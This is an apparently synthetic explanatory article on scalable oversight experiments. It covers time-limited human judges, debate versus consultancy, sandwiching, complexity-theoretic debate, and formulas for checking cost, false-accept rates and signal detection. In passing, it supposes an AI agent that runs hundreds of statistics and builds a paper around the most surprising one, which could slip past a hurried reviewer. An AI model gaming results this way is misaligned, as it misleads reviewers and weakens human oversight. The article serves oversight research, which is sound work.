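# Measuring human checking cost in time-limited oversight experiments

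## Why researchers put judges on a clock

A time-limited oversight experiment measures how well people, called judges, can tell right answers from wrong ones when they have only a few minutes to check and the answers come from a source that knows more than they do. The source may be an AI system or a human expert playing the part of one. The experimenter, unlike the judge, knows the correct answers, and so can count the judge's mistakes and compare them with the time the judge took.

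These experiments belong to AI safety research. People already supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, and part of that supervision feeds back into training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, rewards a model for outputs that human raters prefer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this method will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are. So it matters how often raters make mistakes and how much more time they would need to make fewer.

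### Two answers and two minutes

Suppose a reader has two minutes to decide which of two answers about a 5,000-word story is right. An AI system has read the whole story and recommends one of them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a story of that length usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so the reader will get through about a tenth of it. The reader can search for a name from the question or look up any passage the system quotes before choosing.

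In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story and 30 more seconds to settle on an answer. One question asked what showed the humility of Si, a space pilot. The right answer was that Si had no idea people would treat him as a celebrity at an upscale bar. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. Hired writers had composed an argument for each answer, and both arguments came with genuine quotations from the story. A judge can look up the quotations and find them all, but it is much harder to see in 90 seconds which ones matter, because that depends on the rest of the story. Across all the questions, workers who saw the quotations did better than workers who had only the story, and adding the arguments did not clearly help further.

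The same difficulty arises in tasks very different from reading tests. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that completes a social science research project. Nobody has told the agent not to calculate hundreds of statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one. If it did, a reviewer with only an afternoon and the finished paper might well miss it.

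### Testing oversight when the judge cannot check

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably assess alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the challenge as getting a reliable training signal when human supervision is "scarce, limited, or less capable than the systems being supervised". This description covers both overseers who lack the ability to judge the work and those who have the ability but not the time.

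If the judges in an experiment on such methods cannot tell whether the answers are right, someone else must be able to, or the experiment cannot be scored. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a solution that researchers now call sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The weaker group tries to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, and the experts' judgments then show whether the group succeeded. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot code oversee a model that writes short programs, and expert software engineers set the standard. In another, people who are fluent in English or French, and barely know the other language, oversee a model that translates between the two. Cotra argues that the design gives researchers practice. People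 may one day have to supervise systems more capable than any available expert, and it would be better to make mistakes earlier, while experts can still identify them.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts. Participants chatted with an AI assistant that often got things wrong while they answered specialised exam questions and, under a five-minute limit, questions about long stories. On both tasks, people with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and they beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points.

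In Cotra's examples, the weak judges are people without the relevant training. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested an easier way to get weak judges, which is to take people who could do the task and give them "insufficient time" to do it. A short limit turns a capable reader into a weak judge within minutes, and the experimenter can reverse this by lifting the limit. The limit also reproduces a real constraint on oversight, the shortage of hours. It represents that shortage directly, but using it to represent a lack of ability assumes that a hurried person fails in much the same way as an ignorant one, and that assumption needs evidence. Parrish and colleagues acknowledged that their limit made the task "more artificial than we'd like".

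### Debate and consultancy

Debate is the method researchers have tested most often on such judges. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In the case of Si and the gold watch, an opponent could reply that the quoted passage shows a man who wanted a more tangible reward, which does not suggest humility. The judge only has to recognise that flaw once the opponent has pointed it out. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

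To find out whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. In consultancy, one informed party argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question that party before deciding. The researchers meant it as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, where a person has one well-informed but possibly unreliable source.

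In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges never saw the story, only the excerpts that the debaters chose to reveal. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, since the team added consultancy some months after it had started to collect debates. Judges lost a little of their final score for every extra round, which served a similar purpose to a time limit. Michael and colleagues explain that with unlimited rounds, the debaters could reveal the entire story, and the judge would then know as much as they did, leaving no knowledge gap to study.

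Other results are less favorable to debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) followed up the 90-second study by adding a round of counter-arguments and allowing five minutes per judgment. Judges did no better with the arguments than without them. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy on questions about scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it.

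Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because the studies differ in how long the judge had, whether the judge could look at the source, and how skilled the debaters were. Any of these differences could explain why the results disagree. To ask precisely whether debate helps, one has to say how much of the judge's time it may use and what else the judge could have done with that time.

### What a weak verifier can do in theory

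The hope behind debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. Theorists model this with a prover, which has great computing power and may be dishonest, and a bounded verifier, which has limited computation. The verifier must accept the prover's true claims (completeness) and reject the false ones (soundness).

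"Limited" has an exact meaning here. The verifier runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the question. If the verifier has to answer alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one prover may hand it a piece of evidence to check, it can handle the class NP, to which the factoring example belongs. Irving and colleagues add a second prover who argues back. With two moves, a claim stands if there is some statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge still accepts:

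∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

where *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's procedure. Each further move adds another layer of "there is" or "for every". If the number of moves may grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, optimal play lets the same weak judge settle every problem in PSPACE. That class contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, and theorists believe it to be much larger than NP.

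A counting problem, adapted from one of theirs, shows how this can be possible. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below one million. The judge cannot test a million numbers, so Alice also states how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. Besides some addition, the judge only has to test whether that number is prime to know who lied.

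### From growth rates to minutes

These theorems describe how the work grows as questions get longer. They leave out constant factors, because the growth rate outweighs any constant when questions are long enough. This measure is called an asymptotic cost. An overseer, however, has to spend a specific number of minutes on a particular answer. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only", and the difference between asymptotic cost and actual minutes is one good reason for that caution.

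Recent theory has come closer to counting the judge's effort. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read to decide correctly. In their main construction, Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that does not follow. For a computation of *m* steps, the judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and then three more bits to check that step. The total, log₂ *m* + 3, grows slowly with *m*, and they conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries.

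The figure of twenty is the minimum for a problem whose answer depends on every bit of the input, but the number of queries that the construction guarantees depends on *m*. If the computation has as many steps as the square of the input length, the guarantee is 43 queries, and with the cube it is 63. Asymptotic notation treats all of these as the same result. More importantly, a query reads a single bit, and people do not check arguments bit by bit. If a human "query" means deciding whether a quotation supports a sentence, 63 of them would take about ten minutes at ten seconds each, or more than ten hours at ten minutes each. The theorem does not determine which is closer to the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debates between real language models show the predicted scaling at all.

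The protocol of Li and colleagues illustrates the same point. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, Bob chooses one to pursue, and after several levels a human judges the last one. In their worked example, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false sub-claim at each level where Alice is lying. Over five levels, that guarantees only a 1-in-1,024 chance of ending on a false one. If his actual chance is no higher than that, the debate must run about a thousand times on average to expose Alice. Theorists can still count this as efficient, but at one minute per judgment it would take a human judge about 17 hours.

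In most of this theory, the verifier makes no mistakes, although some newer work, such as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), allows for a human who gets a check wrong. In the prime-counting debate, a judge who gets one addition in fifty wrong will make at least one mistake in about a third of 20-round debates. Real judges also make worse errors than wrong additions. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe an informal debate that the lying debater won, on a question in theoretical computer science. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. Irving and Askell suspect that debate makes judges above some threshold of ability better and lets debaters exploit those below it. They offer this as an intuition and do not claim to know which side of the threshold people fall on.

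Researchers have to measure how long a person takes to do one check, how often the person gets it wrong, and how quickly the errors fall when the person has more time. These are facts about people, so a proof can't establish them.

To compare oversight methods at equal checking cost, an experimenter must first define a verdict, its cost and its errors, and then decide how to weaken the judges, how long to give them, which answers to show them, and how to recruit and pay them. The experimenter must then ask how closely a time-limited judge resembles the bounded verifier in the theory, and how far a result from a few minutes of judging extends to much stronger AI systems.

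## Defining a verdict, its cost and its errors

A verdict is a judge's completed decision on one answer, which can be to accept, reject or, where the rules allow it, abstain. Under a time limit, some judges will run out of time before deciding, so the experimenter should settle beforehand how to count those cases. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI models that review computer code and counted an unfinished review as a failure to accept. Dropping unfinished cases instead will probably exclude the hardest questions from the error rates, and may exclude the time spent on them from the cost.

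The form of the question also determines whether an experimenter can count false accepts and false rejects separately. In the two-answer reading tests of Parrish and colleagues, a judge who picks the wrong answer also rejects the right one, so every mistake is both a false accept and a false reject. To separate them, the experimenter has to show the judge a single answer, or say which answer the system recommends, and ask whether to accept it.

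### Which minutes count

The cost of a verdict is

person-hours per verdict = all human working time ÷ number of verdicts

and most of the difficulty is in the word "all". Suppose 20 judges each check 30 answers. They may spend up to six minutes on each answer, and they use four on average. The clock then shows 40 hours for 600 verdicts. But the judges also spent a minute reading each question before the clock started (10 hours), and each of them had 45 minutes of training (15 hours). To find them, the experimenter gave 60 applicants a 15-minute screening test (15 hours). Another 10 hours of judging went to waste because the people who did it were clicking at random. The total is 90 hours, or nine minutes per verdict, which is more than twice what the clock shows.

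Training and screening make up 30 of those hours, and they happen only once. If the same judges gave 6,000 verdicts, set-up would add about 20 seconds to each verdict instead of three minutes. It is therefore best to report set-up hours separately from the hours that recur with every verdict.

When several people judge the same answer, the number of verdicts depends on how their judgments are used. If three people judge an answer and the majority decides, they produce one verdict, and its cost is the total time all three spend. If the experimenter collects three judgments only to estimate the error rate more precisely, each judgment is a separate verdict.

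The total should also include the time of human debaters and assistants. A debate in which two people work for 30 minutes each and a judge decides in ten takes 70 person-minutes per verdict. An AI system might one day do the debaters' 60 minutes of work, so the judge's ten minutes should be reported separately. Michael and colleagues took points off a judge's score for each extra round, but this penalty does not replace the count of person-minutes because it is not a measure of time.

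The time budget, the time used and the paid time are easy to confuse. The budget is the longest a judge may take, and the experimenter sets it. The time used is how long the judge actually took, which the experiment measures. Paid time depends on the contract. For example, a worker who receives a flat fee based on six minutes and finishes in four is paid for two minutes without checking. Person-hours per verdict should be calculated from the time used. If the experimenter above had multiplied the budget by the number of verdicts, they would have counted 60 hours of judging instead of 40.

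A cost per verdict means little without error rates, because even a complete count of the minutes can reward careless work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief. One checks its figures against the source documents, corrects two wrong ones and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. On Lijo's account, the second analyst has only postponed the other 28 minutes of work, which will fall to whoever finds the two wrong figures.

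### Counting the errors

Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong and *t* the person-hours per verdict. The other quantities are:

false-accept rate *a* = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers judged

false-reject rate *r* = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers judged

accuracy = *w*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)

residual error among accepted answers = *wa* ÷ (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*))

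cost per error caught = *t* ÷ (*w*(1 − *a*))

The false-accept rate is the number of wrong answers the judge accepted divided by the total number of wrong answers, while the residual error divides the same number by the total number of accepted answers. The two can differ greatly.

In an invented case, judges check 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. At six minutes each, checking takes 100 person-hours. If the judges accept 30% of the wrong answers and reject 10% of the right ones, they catch 70 errors, and 30 wrong answers remain among the 840 they accept, a residual error of 3.6%. If they instead spend 12 minutes on each answer and the rates fall to 20% and 5%, checking takes 200 person-hours. They then catch 80 errors, and 20 wrong answers remain among the 875 they accept, a residual error of 2.3%.

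The average cost per error caught rises from 1.4 hours to 2.5. That looks like a modest increase, but it hides what the extra time achieved. The additional 100 hours caught only ten more errors, at ten hours each. Anyone deciding whether to lengthen the check needs this marginal cost, which is the extra time divided by the extra errors caught:

(*t*₂ − *t*₁) ÷ (*w*(*a*₁ − *a*₂))

With the longer check, judges also accepted 45 right answers that the hurried judges would have rejected, but the marginal cost per error does not account for them.

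Whether ten hours per error is too much depends on how long the error would take to deal with later. Lijo proposes reporting the length of time at which the decision flips, an idea taken from health economics. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, so it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. The same reasoning works for the invented case if it covers both kinds of error. If an accepted wrong answer takes *C* hours to deal with and a rejected right answer takes *D*, the 12-minute check is better when 10*C* + 45*D* is more than 100. If replacing a rejected right answer takes an hour, the 12-minute check is better when an accepted error takes more than 5.5 hours to deal with. If replacing it takes two hours, that threshold drops to one hour.

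Real figures of this kind are rare, but *FactReview* (2026) provides some. Ten graduate students with reviewing experience looked for problems in 36 research papers. Without help, they found 5.6 known issues per paper in 95.6 minutes, or about 17 minutes per issue. With an AI system that checks a paper's claims, they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes, or less than three minutes per issue. Person-hours don't include the model calls, which cost about $3.20 per paper. Minutes per issue don't show how many sound passages a reviewer wrongly criticised.

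### Why accuracy misleads

In the invented case, accuracy is 88% at six minutes and 93.5% at 12. A judge who accepted everything without reading it would score 90%, which is higher than the six-minute judges, but would catch no errors.

A common remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of 1 − *a* and 1 − *r*. It gives the accept-everything judge 50%, the six-minute judges 80% and the 12-minute judges 87.5%. Shen and colleagues use it because it does not depend on how many answers are wrong. But it treats a false accept and a false reject as equally bad, which is seldom true.

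The share of wrong answers, or base rate, also changes what the same judges achieve. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the judges have to check 10,000 answers to encounter 100 wrong ones.

| | 10% wrong, 6 min | 10% wrong, 12 min | 1% wrong, 6 min | 1% wrong, 12 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Person-hours | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors caught | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
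| Wrong answers accepted | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Right answers rejected | 90 | 45 | 990 | 495 |
| Residual error | 3.6% | 2.3% | 0.34% | 0.21% |
| Hours per error caught | 1.4 | 2.5 | 14.3 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 93.5% | 89.8% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy if all accepted | 90% | 90% | 99% | 99% |

The residual error is about a tenth of what it was, although the judges have not improved. Each error caught takes ten times as much checking time, and the ten extra errors that the longer check catches now take 100 hours each. At six minutes the judges reject 1,060 answers, of which 990 are right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about monitoring software agents, where a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions raises 10,000 false alarms for every million of them. When errors are this rare, the main benefit of the longer check is that it rejects 495 fewer right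 answers.

Mistakes in the answer key also distort the false-accept rate more when wrong answers are rare. Suppose the key marks 99 of the 9,900 right answers (1%) as wrong. The six-minute judges would correctly accept about 89 of them, but the experimenter would count those as false accepts and report a false-accept rate of about 60% instead of the true 30%. Such mistakes do happen. When Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels of their 90 code changes, they altered 11.

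### Sensitivity and the criterion

A judge can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or simply by rejecting more answers. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each answer makes the judge suspicious to some degree, and that wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average. It also assumes that suspicion follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong answers. The judge rejects an answer when suspicion passes a threshold.

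Here the hit rate *H* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, so *H* = 1 − *a*. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right answers that the judge rejects, so *F* = *r*. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½(z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The judge leans towards accepting when c is positive and towards rejecting when it is negative. Some researchers count acceptance as the positive response, which reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′.

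For the six-minute judges, d′ is z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.524 + 1.282, or about 1.81. For the 12-minute judges, it is 2.49. The criterion rises only from 0.38 to 0.40. In this invented case, the extra time made the judges better at telling right from wrong without making them stricter.

On a test where half the answers are wrong, suppose a lenient judge accepts 30% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones, while a strict judge accepts 10% of the wrong answers and rejects 30% of the right ones. Both are 80% accurate and have a d′ of 1.81, but c is 0.38 for the lenient judge and −0.38 for the strict one. On the 1,000 answers with 100 errors, the lenient judge would accept 840 answers, including 30 errors, and reject 90 right ones. The strict judge would accept 640 answers, including ten errors, and reject 270 right ones.

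Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared two AI judges on whether documents supported each of 495 claims. Jev, a cheap specialised model, was right about 79.8% of the claims, and GPT-6 Astra was right about 78.4%. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, and Astra 14.1%. The published counts imply that Jev rejected about 18% of the supported claims and Astra about 27%. These rates give d′ values of 1.64 for Jev and 1.70 for Astra, so the models were about equally good at telling supported from unsupported claims and differed mainly in how readily they accepted a claim.

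The way a system presents its help can shift the criterion of human judges. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw the system's recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who had no help. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden the resulting change in errors. People who could explore the evidence with the system, but saw no recommendation, had about the same criterion as those without help. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

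Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that AI judges shifted towards rejection. Five models checked an assistant's recommendations, which came with increasingly detailed accounts of the checks the assistant claimed to have made. On average the models caught more than 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail, but the most affected model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

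Small samples cause two problems for d′. First, a judge may catch every error, which gives a hit rate of 100%, and z(1) is infinite. One common fix replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of wrong answers, so a perfect record on 20 wrong answers counts as 97.5%. Second, the estimates are noisy. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 right answers measures a d′ of about 1.6 with a standard error of about 0.25. By the same approximation, if the six-minute and 12-minute judges each checked that many answers, the difference of 0.68 between their d′ values would have a standard error of about 0.33, so the experiment could only just detect it.

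Research on visual search gives a reason to doubt the assumption in the table above that judges' error rates stay the same when wrong answers become rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets, for example in medical images or simulated baggage. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their sensitivity (their ability to tell targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. The increase in reluctance was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

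If the six-minute judges behaved this way, their d′ would stay at 1.81 while their false-accept rate doubled to 60% and their false-reject rate fell to about 2%. Among the 10,000 answers, they would catch 40 errors instead of 70, with 25 hours of judging per error caught, and reject about 195 right answers instead of 990. They might not behave this way, because weighing an argument differs from searching an image, and in some classification tasks without feedback the criterion moves the other way. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong may therefore give a good estimate of d′ but a poor estimate of how many errors the same judges would accept in ordinary use.

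### Abstention and stated confidence

A judge who may abstain can lower both error rates by deciding fewer cases. The experimenter should therefore report coverage, the share of answers the judge decided, and state the denominator of each error rate. If a judge faces 100 wrong answers, abstains on 40 and accepts 12, the false-accept rate is 12% of all the wrong answers but 20% of the 60 the judge decided.

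Do Rosario and Atef found that Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims when it decided every claim. When it decided only the 35.2% of claims about which it was most confident, it accepted 2.1% of the unsupported claims among them. Someone still had to give a verdict on the remaining two-thirds, and the comparison should include the cost of those verdicts.

Judges can also state the probability that an answer is right, which conveys more than a bare accept or reject. They are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers they give an 80% chance of being right turn out to be right. Calibration does not guarantee sensitivity. In the case with 100 errors among 1,000 answers, a judge who says "90%" every time is perfectly calibrated but identifies none of the errors.

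If judges earn a bonus for their stated probabilities, the bonus should reward them for saying what they believe. A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is a penalty of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A judge whose true belief is *q* expects a penalty of

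*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. It might seem just as fair to charge the plain distance between *p* and *y*, but that rule is not proper. A judge who is 70% sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln of the probability the judge gave to the true outcome, so it grows without limit for judges who are certain and wrong. In Do Rosario and Atef's data, ten such claims accounted for 62% of Jev's total penalty, and the exact figure depended on a cap the researchers had to choose. With human judges, an experimenter can limit the scale to between 1% and 99%.

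Brier scores also depend on the base rate. When 10% of the answers are wrong, a judge who always says "90%" scores 0.09, while one who always says "50%" scores 0.25. A judge's score should therefore appear next to the score from always stating the base rate. Jev's Brier score was 0.153, compared with 0.24 for always saying "60%", the share of claims that were supported.

Stated probabilities also let the experimenter choose the criterion afterwards. With the costs *C* and *D* from above, the best rule is to accept an answer when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *D*). If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold is 90%. The experimenter can apply many thresholds to the same judgments and see which combinations of false accepts and false rejects the judges could have achieved.

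### How recent work defines the burden of checking

Several 2026 papers measure the burden of checking by how much of an AI system's output people still have to inspect. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services. It defines the burden as the share of output that a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors within 1% of all items. When the models gave no confidence ratings, the burden was 100%, because a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. Requiring the models to cite sources and rate their confidence reduced it to 49%, and having them also recheck their own work reduced it to 44%. The remaining errors stayed within the 1% limit in 17 of 20 cases for the 49% figure and in 16 of 20 for the 44% figure.

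Ahuja set the confidence cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Choosing the cut-off with knowledge of where the errors were would have lowered the figure from 49% to 40%.

The share of items to inspect doesn't account for how long each inspection takes or how often the inspector is wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are wrong and a person inspects 490 items, including 90 of the wrong ones. If the inspector makes no mistakes, ten errors remain, which meets the 1% limit. If the inspector has the same 30% false-accept rate as the six-minute judges, they accept 27 of the 90 wrong items, and the remaining error is 3.7%. The inspection takes 49 hours at six minutes per item and 98 hours at 12, but the burden as Ahuja defines it is 49% in both cases.

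*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a measure designed for scientific problems where valid solutions are rare and losing one is a serious mistake. An AI filter first discards candidates, under a strict limit on how many valid ones it may lose. The burden is the number of candidates a person must then review for each valid solution kept. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are valid, and the filter passes 95 valid candidates and 990 invalid ones, the burden is about 11.4 reviews per valid solution. This measure also leaves out how long each review takes and the mistakes the reviewer makes.

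Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, do include human error, but as an assumption. They calculate the reliability of people and an AI system working together as

*R* = *kp* + (1 − *k*)*h*

where *k* is the share of cases that the system decides alone, *p* is the share of those that it gets right, and *h* is the share of the referred cases that people get right. The burden is the smallest 1 − *k* that reaches a target reliability. On 750 audits of patient records, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time on its own and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence ratings were a better guide to its mistakes. Chatrath and colleagues set *h* at 90% for these calculations without measuring it. They recommend also reporting the lowest *h* at which the arrangement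 would still meet its target. Experiments with human judges could supply the real value.

Gan and Gan measure the ability of the people who check in units of d′², because under the standard model the d′² values of independent sources of evidence add up. In their worked example, an organisation's staff catch 50% of errors on their own and 91.1% with an automated checker, with 5% false alarms in both cases. The staff's d′² is 2.71 without the checker and 8.96 with it, so the checker contributes 6.25. People without special training would have a d′² of 0.25, so the staff's capability, the part that comes from expertise, is 2.46. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, they would need a capability of 8.31, more than three times what they have.

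The sum is correct only if the people and the checker make independent mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty reference material, the sum overstates what they can do together. Gan and Gan also point out that their model covers detection but not response time, so an organisation with a deadline would have to add it. For the judges in the invented case, d′² is 3.26 at six minutes per answer and 6.18 at 12, so a figure for human capability needs to be reported with the time per answer.

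## Choosing how to weaken the judge: time, information or expertise

The six-minute judges in the invented case are weak only because they run out of time. An experimenter can also hide evidence that the judge needs, or recruit people who lack the training to judge the answers. An extra hour would help some of these judges more than others. A hurried reader would finish the story and probably answer correctly. A judge who may not see the story would still have nothing new to read. Someone who has never studied chemistry could learn some, but probably not enough for a hard question.

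Extra time reduces errors only if the judge can use it to find something out. A study of how many minutes it takes to catch an error will therefore get very different answers depending on whether it limits the judge's time, information or expertise.

### Limiting time

A judge with a minute or two can often rule out an answer that the text plainly contradicts, but needs longer to connect events from different parts of a long story.

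Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, the set of questions used in all the story-reading experiments mentioned so far. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers read texts of 1,500 to 6,000 words, mainly science fiction stories, and wrote four-option questions about them. Each text has 20 questions, ten from each of two writers.

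A pool of 45 online workers then answered the questions in two ways. In the timed version, five workers answered each question. They could study the question and its options for as long as they liked, then opened the text for 40 seconds and had five more seconds to answer after it disappeared. In the untimed version, three or five workers read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it. They also rated whether each question was clear and how much of the text they needed to answer it.

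| | 45-second limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (guessing gives 25%) | 48.2% | 91.2% |
| Working time per question | about 70 seconds | 2.5 to 3 minutes |
| Average pay per question | $0.33 | $0.73 |
| Average pay per hour | about $17 | about $16 |

The untimed verdicts took only about two and a half times as much working time as the timed ones, because each worker read the text once for 20 questions. A worker who read it for a single question would need 15 to 30 minutes for that verdict. Anyone comparing the working time of timed and untimed judges therefore needs to report how many questions share a reading.

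The 91.2% figure is slightly circular because it measures how often workers agreed with a majority label that their own votes helped set. Pang and colleagues therefore gave 367 of the questions to new untimed readers, three per question, and their majority answer was right 93.5% of the time.

A fixed time limit can weaken judges less as an experiment goes on. Average accuracy under the 45-second limit rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because workers found better ways to search. The wording of the questions also contains clues to the answers. A language model trained on similar questions chose correctly 43.3% of the time when it saw only the question and options. People with 45 seconds of access to the text did not do much better, although they had no such training.

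Short time limits simulate overseers who have the necessary skills but too many cases. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), court staff typically spend about four minutes checking whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. Participants in the study's simulation had less experience, so the researchers gave them ten minutes. This assumes that six more minutes can make up for missing experience. When time ran out, the website also marked every requirement a participant had not finished checking as satisfied. This is the opposite of the rule Shen and colleagues used for unfinished code reviews, and it means that slow checking can produce false accepts.

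Limiting the judge's time is the cheapest of the three restrictions because the experimenter doesn't need debaters or specialists and can recruit the same kind of people for the timed and untimed groups.

### Questions that hurried readers got wrong

Most debate experiments use the hard subset of QuALITY, the questions that most timed readers got wrong although untimed readers agreed on a clear answer. This subset contains 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. Writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each such question, so they had good reason to write questions that readers couldn't answer by skimming.

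Later researchers narrowed the subset further. Michael and colleagues dropped hard questions that a reader could settle with a sentence or two of context. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly and fewer than half of the timed readers did.

These filters make sense in a test of debate, because they leave the judges plenty of room to improve, but they are a poor basis for measuring how much a time limit reduces accuracy. At most two of the five timed readers can have answered a hard question correctly, so their accuracy on the subset can't exceed 40%, whatever effect the time limit had.

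Luck accounts for some of the gap. Suppose all the questions were equally difficult and each timed reader had a 48% chance of getting any of them right. At least three of the five readers would still fail on about 54% of the questions by chance. Their accuracy on this "hard" set would be about 31%, but a new group of timed readers would score 48% on the same questions. If untimed readers scored 91% throughout, the time limit would really lower accuracy by 43 points, but the measured drop on the hard set would be 60 points.

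The real questions do differ in difficulty. The new untimed readers got 89.1% of the hard questions right and 97.0% of the easy ones. The best language model that Pang and colleagues tested scored 46.1% on the hard subset and 55.4% on the full set. However, untimed readers judged that 26.1% of hard questions required at least a third of the text, only slightly more than the 21.7% for easy questions. The "hard" label probably reflects both real difficulty and bad luck. Even without the luck, the subset would overstate the effect of a time limit on ordinary questions, because it over-represents questions that take a long time to answer.

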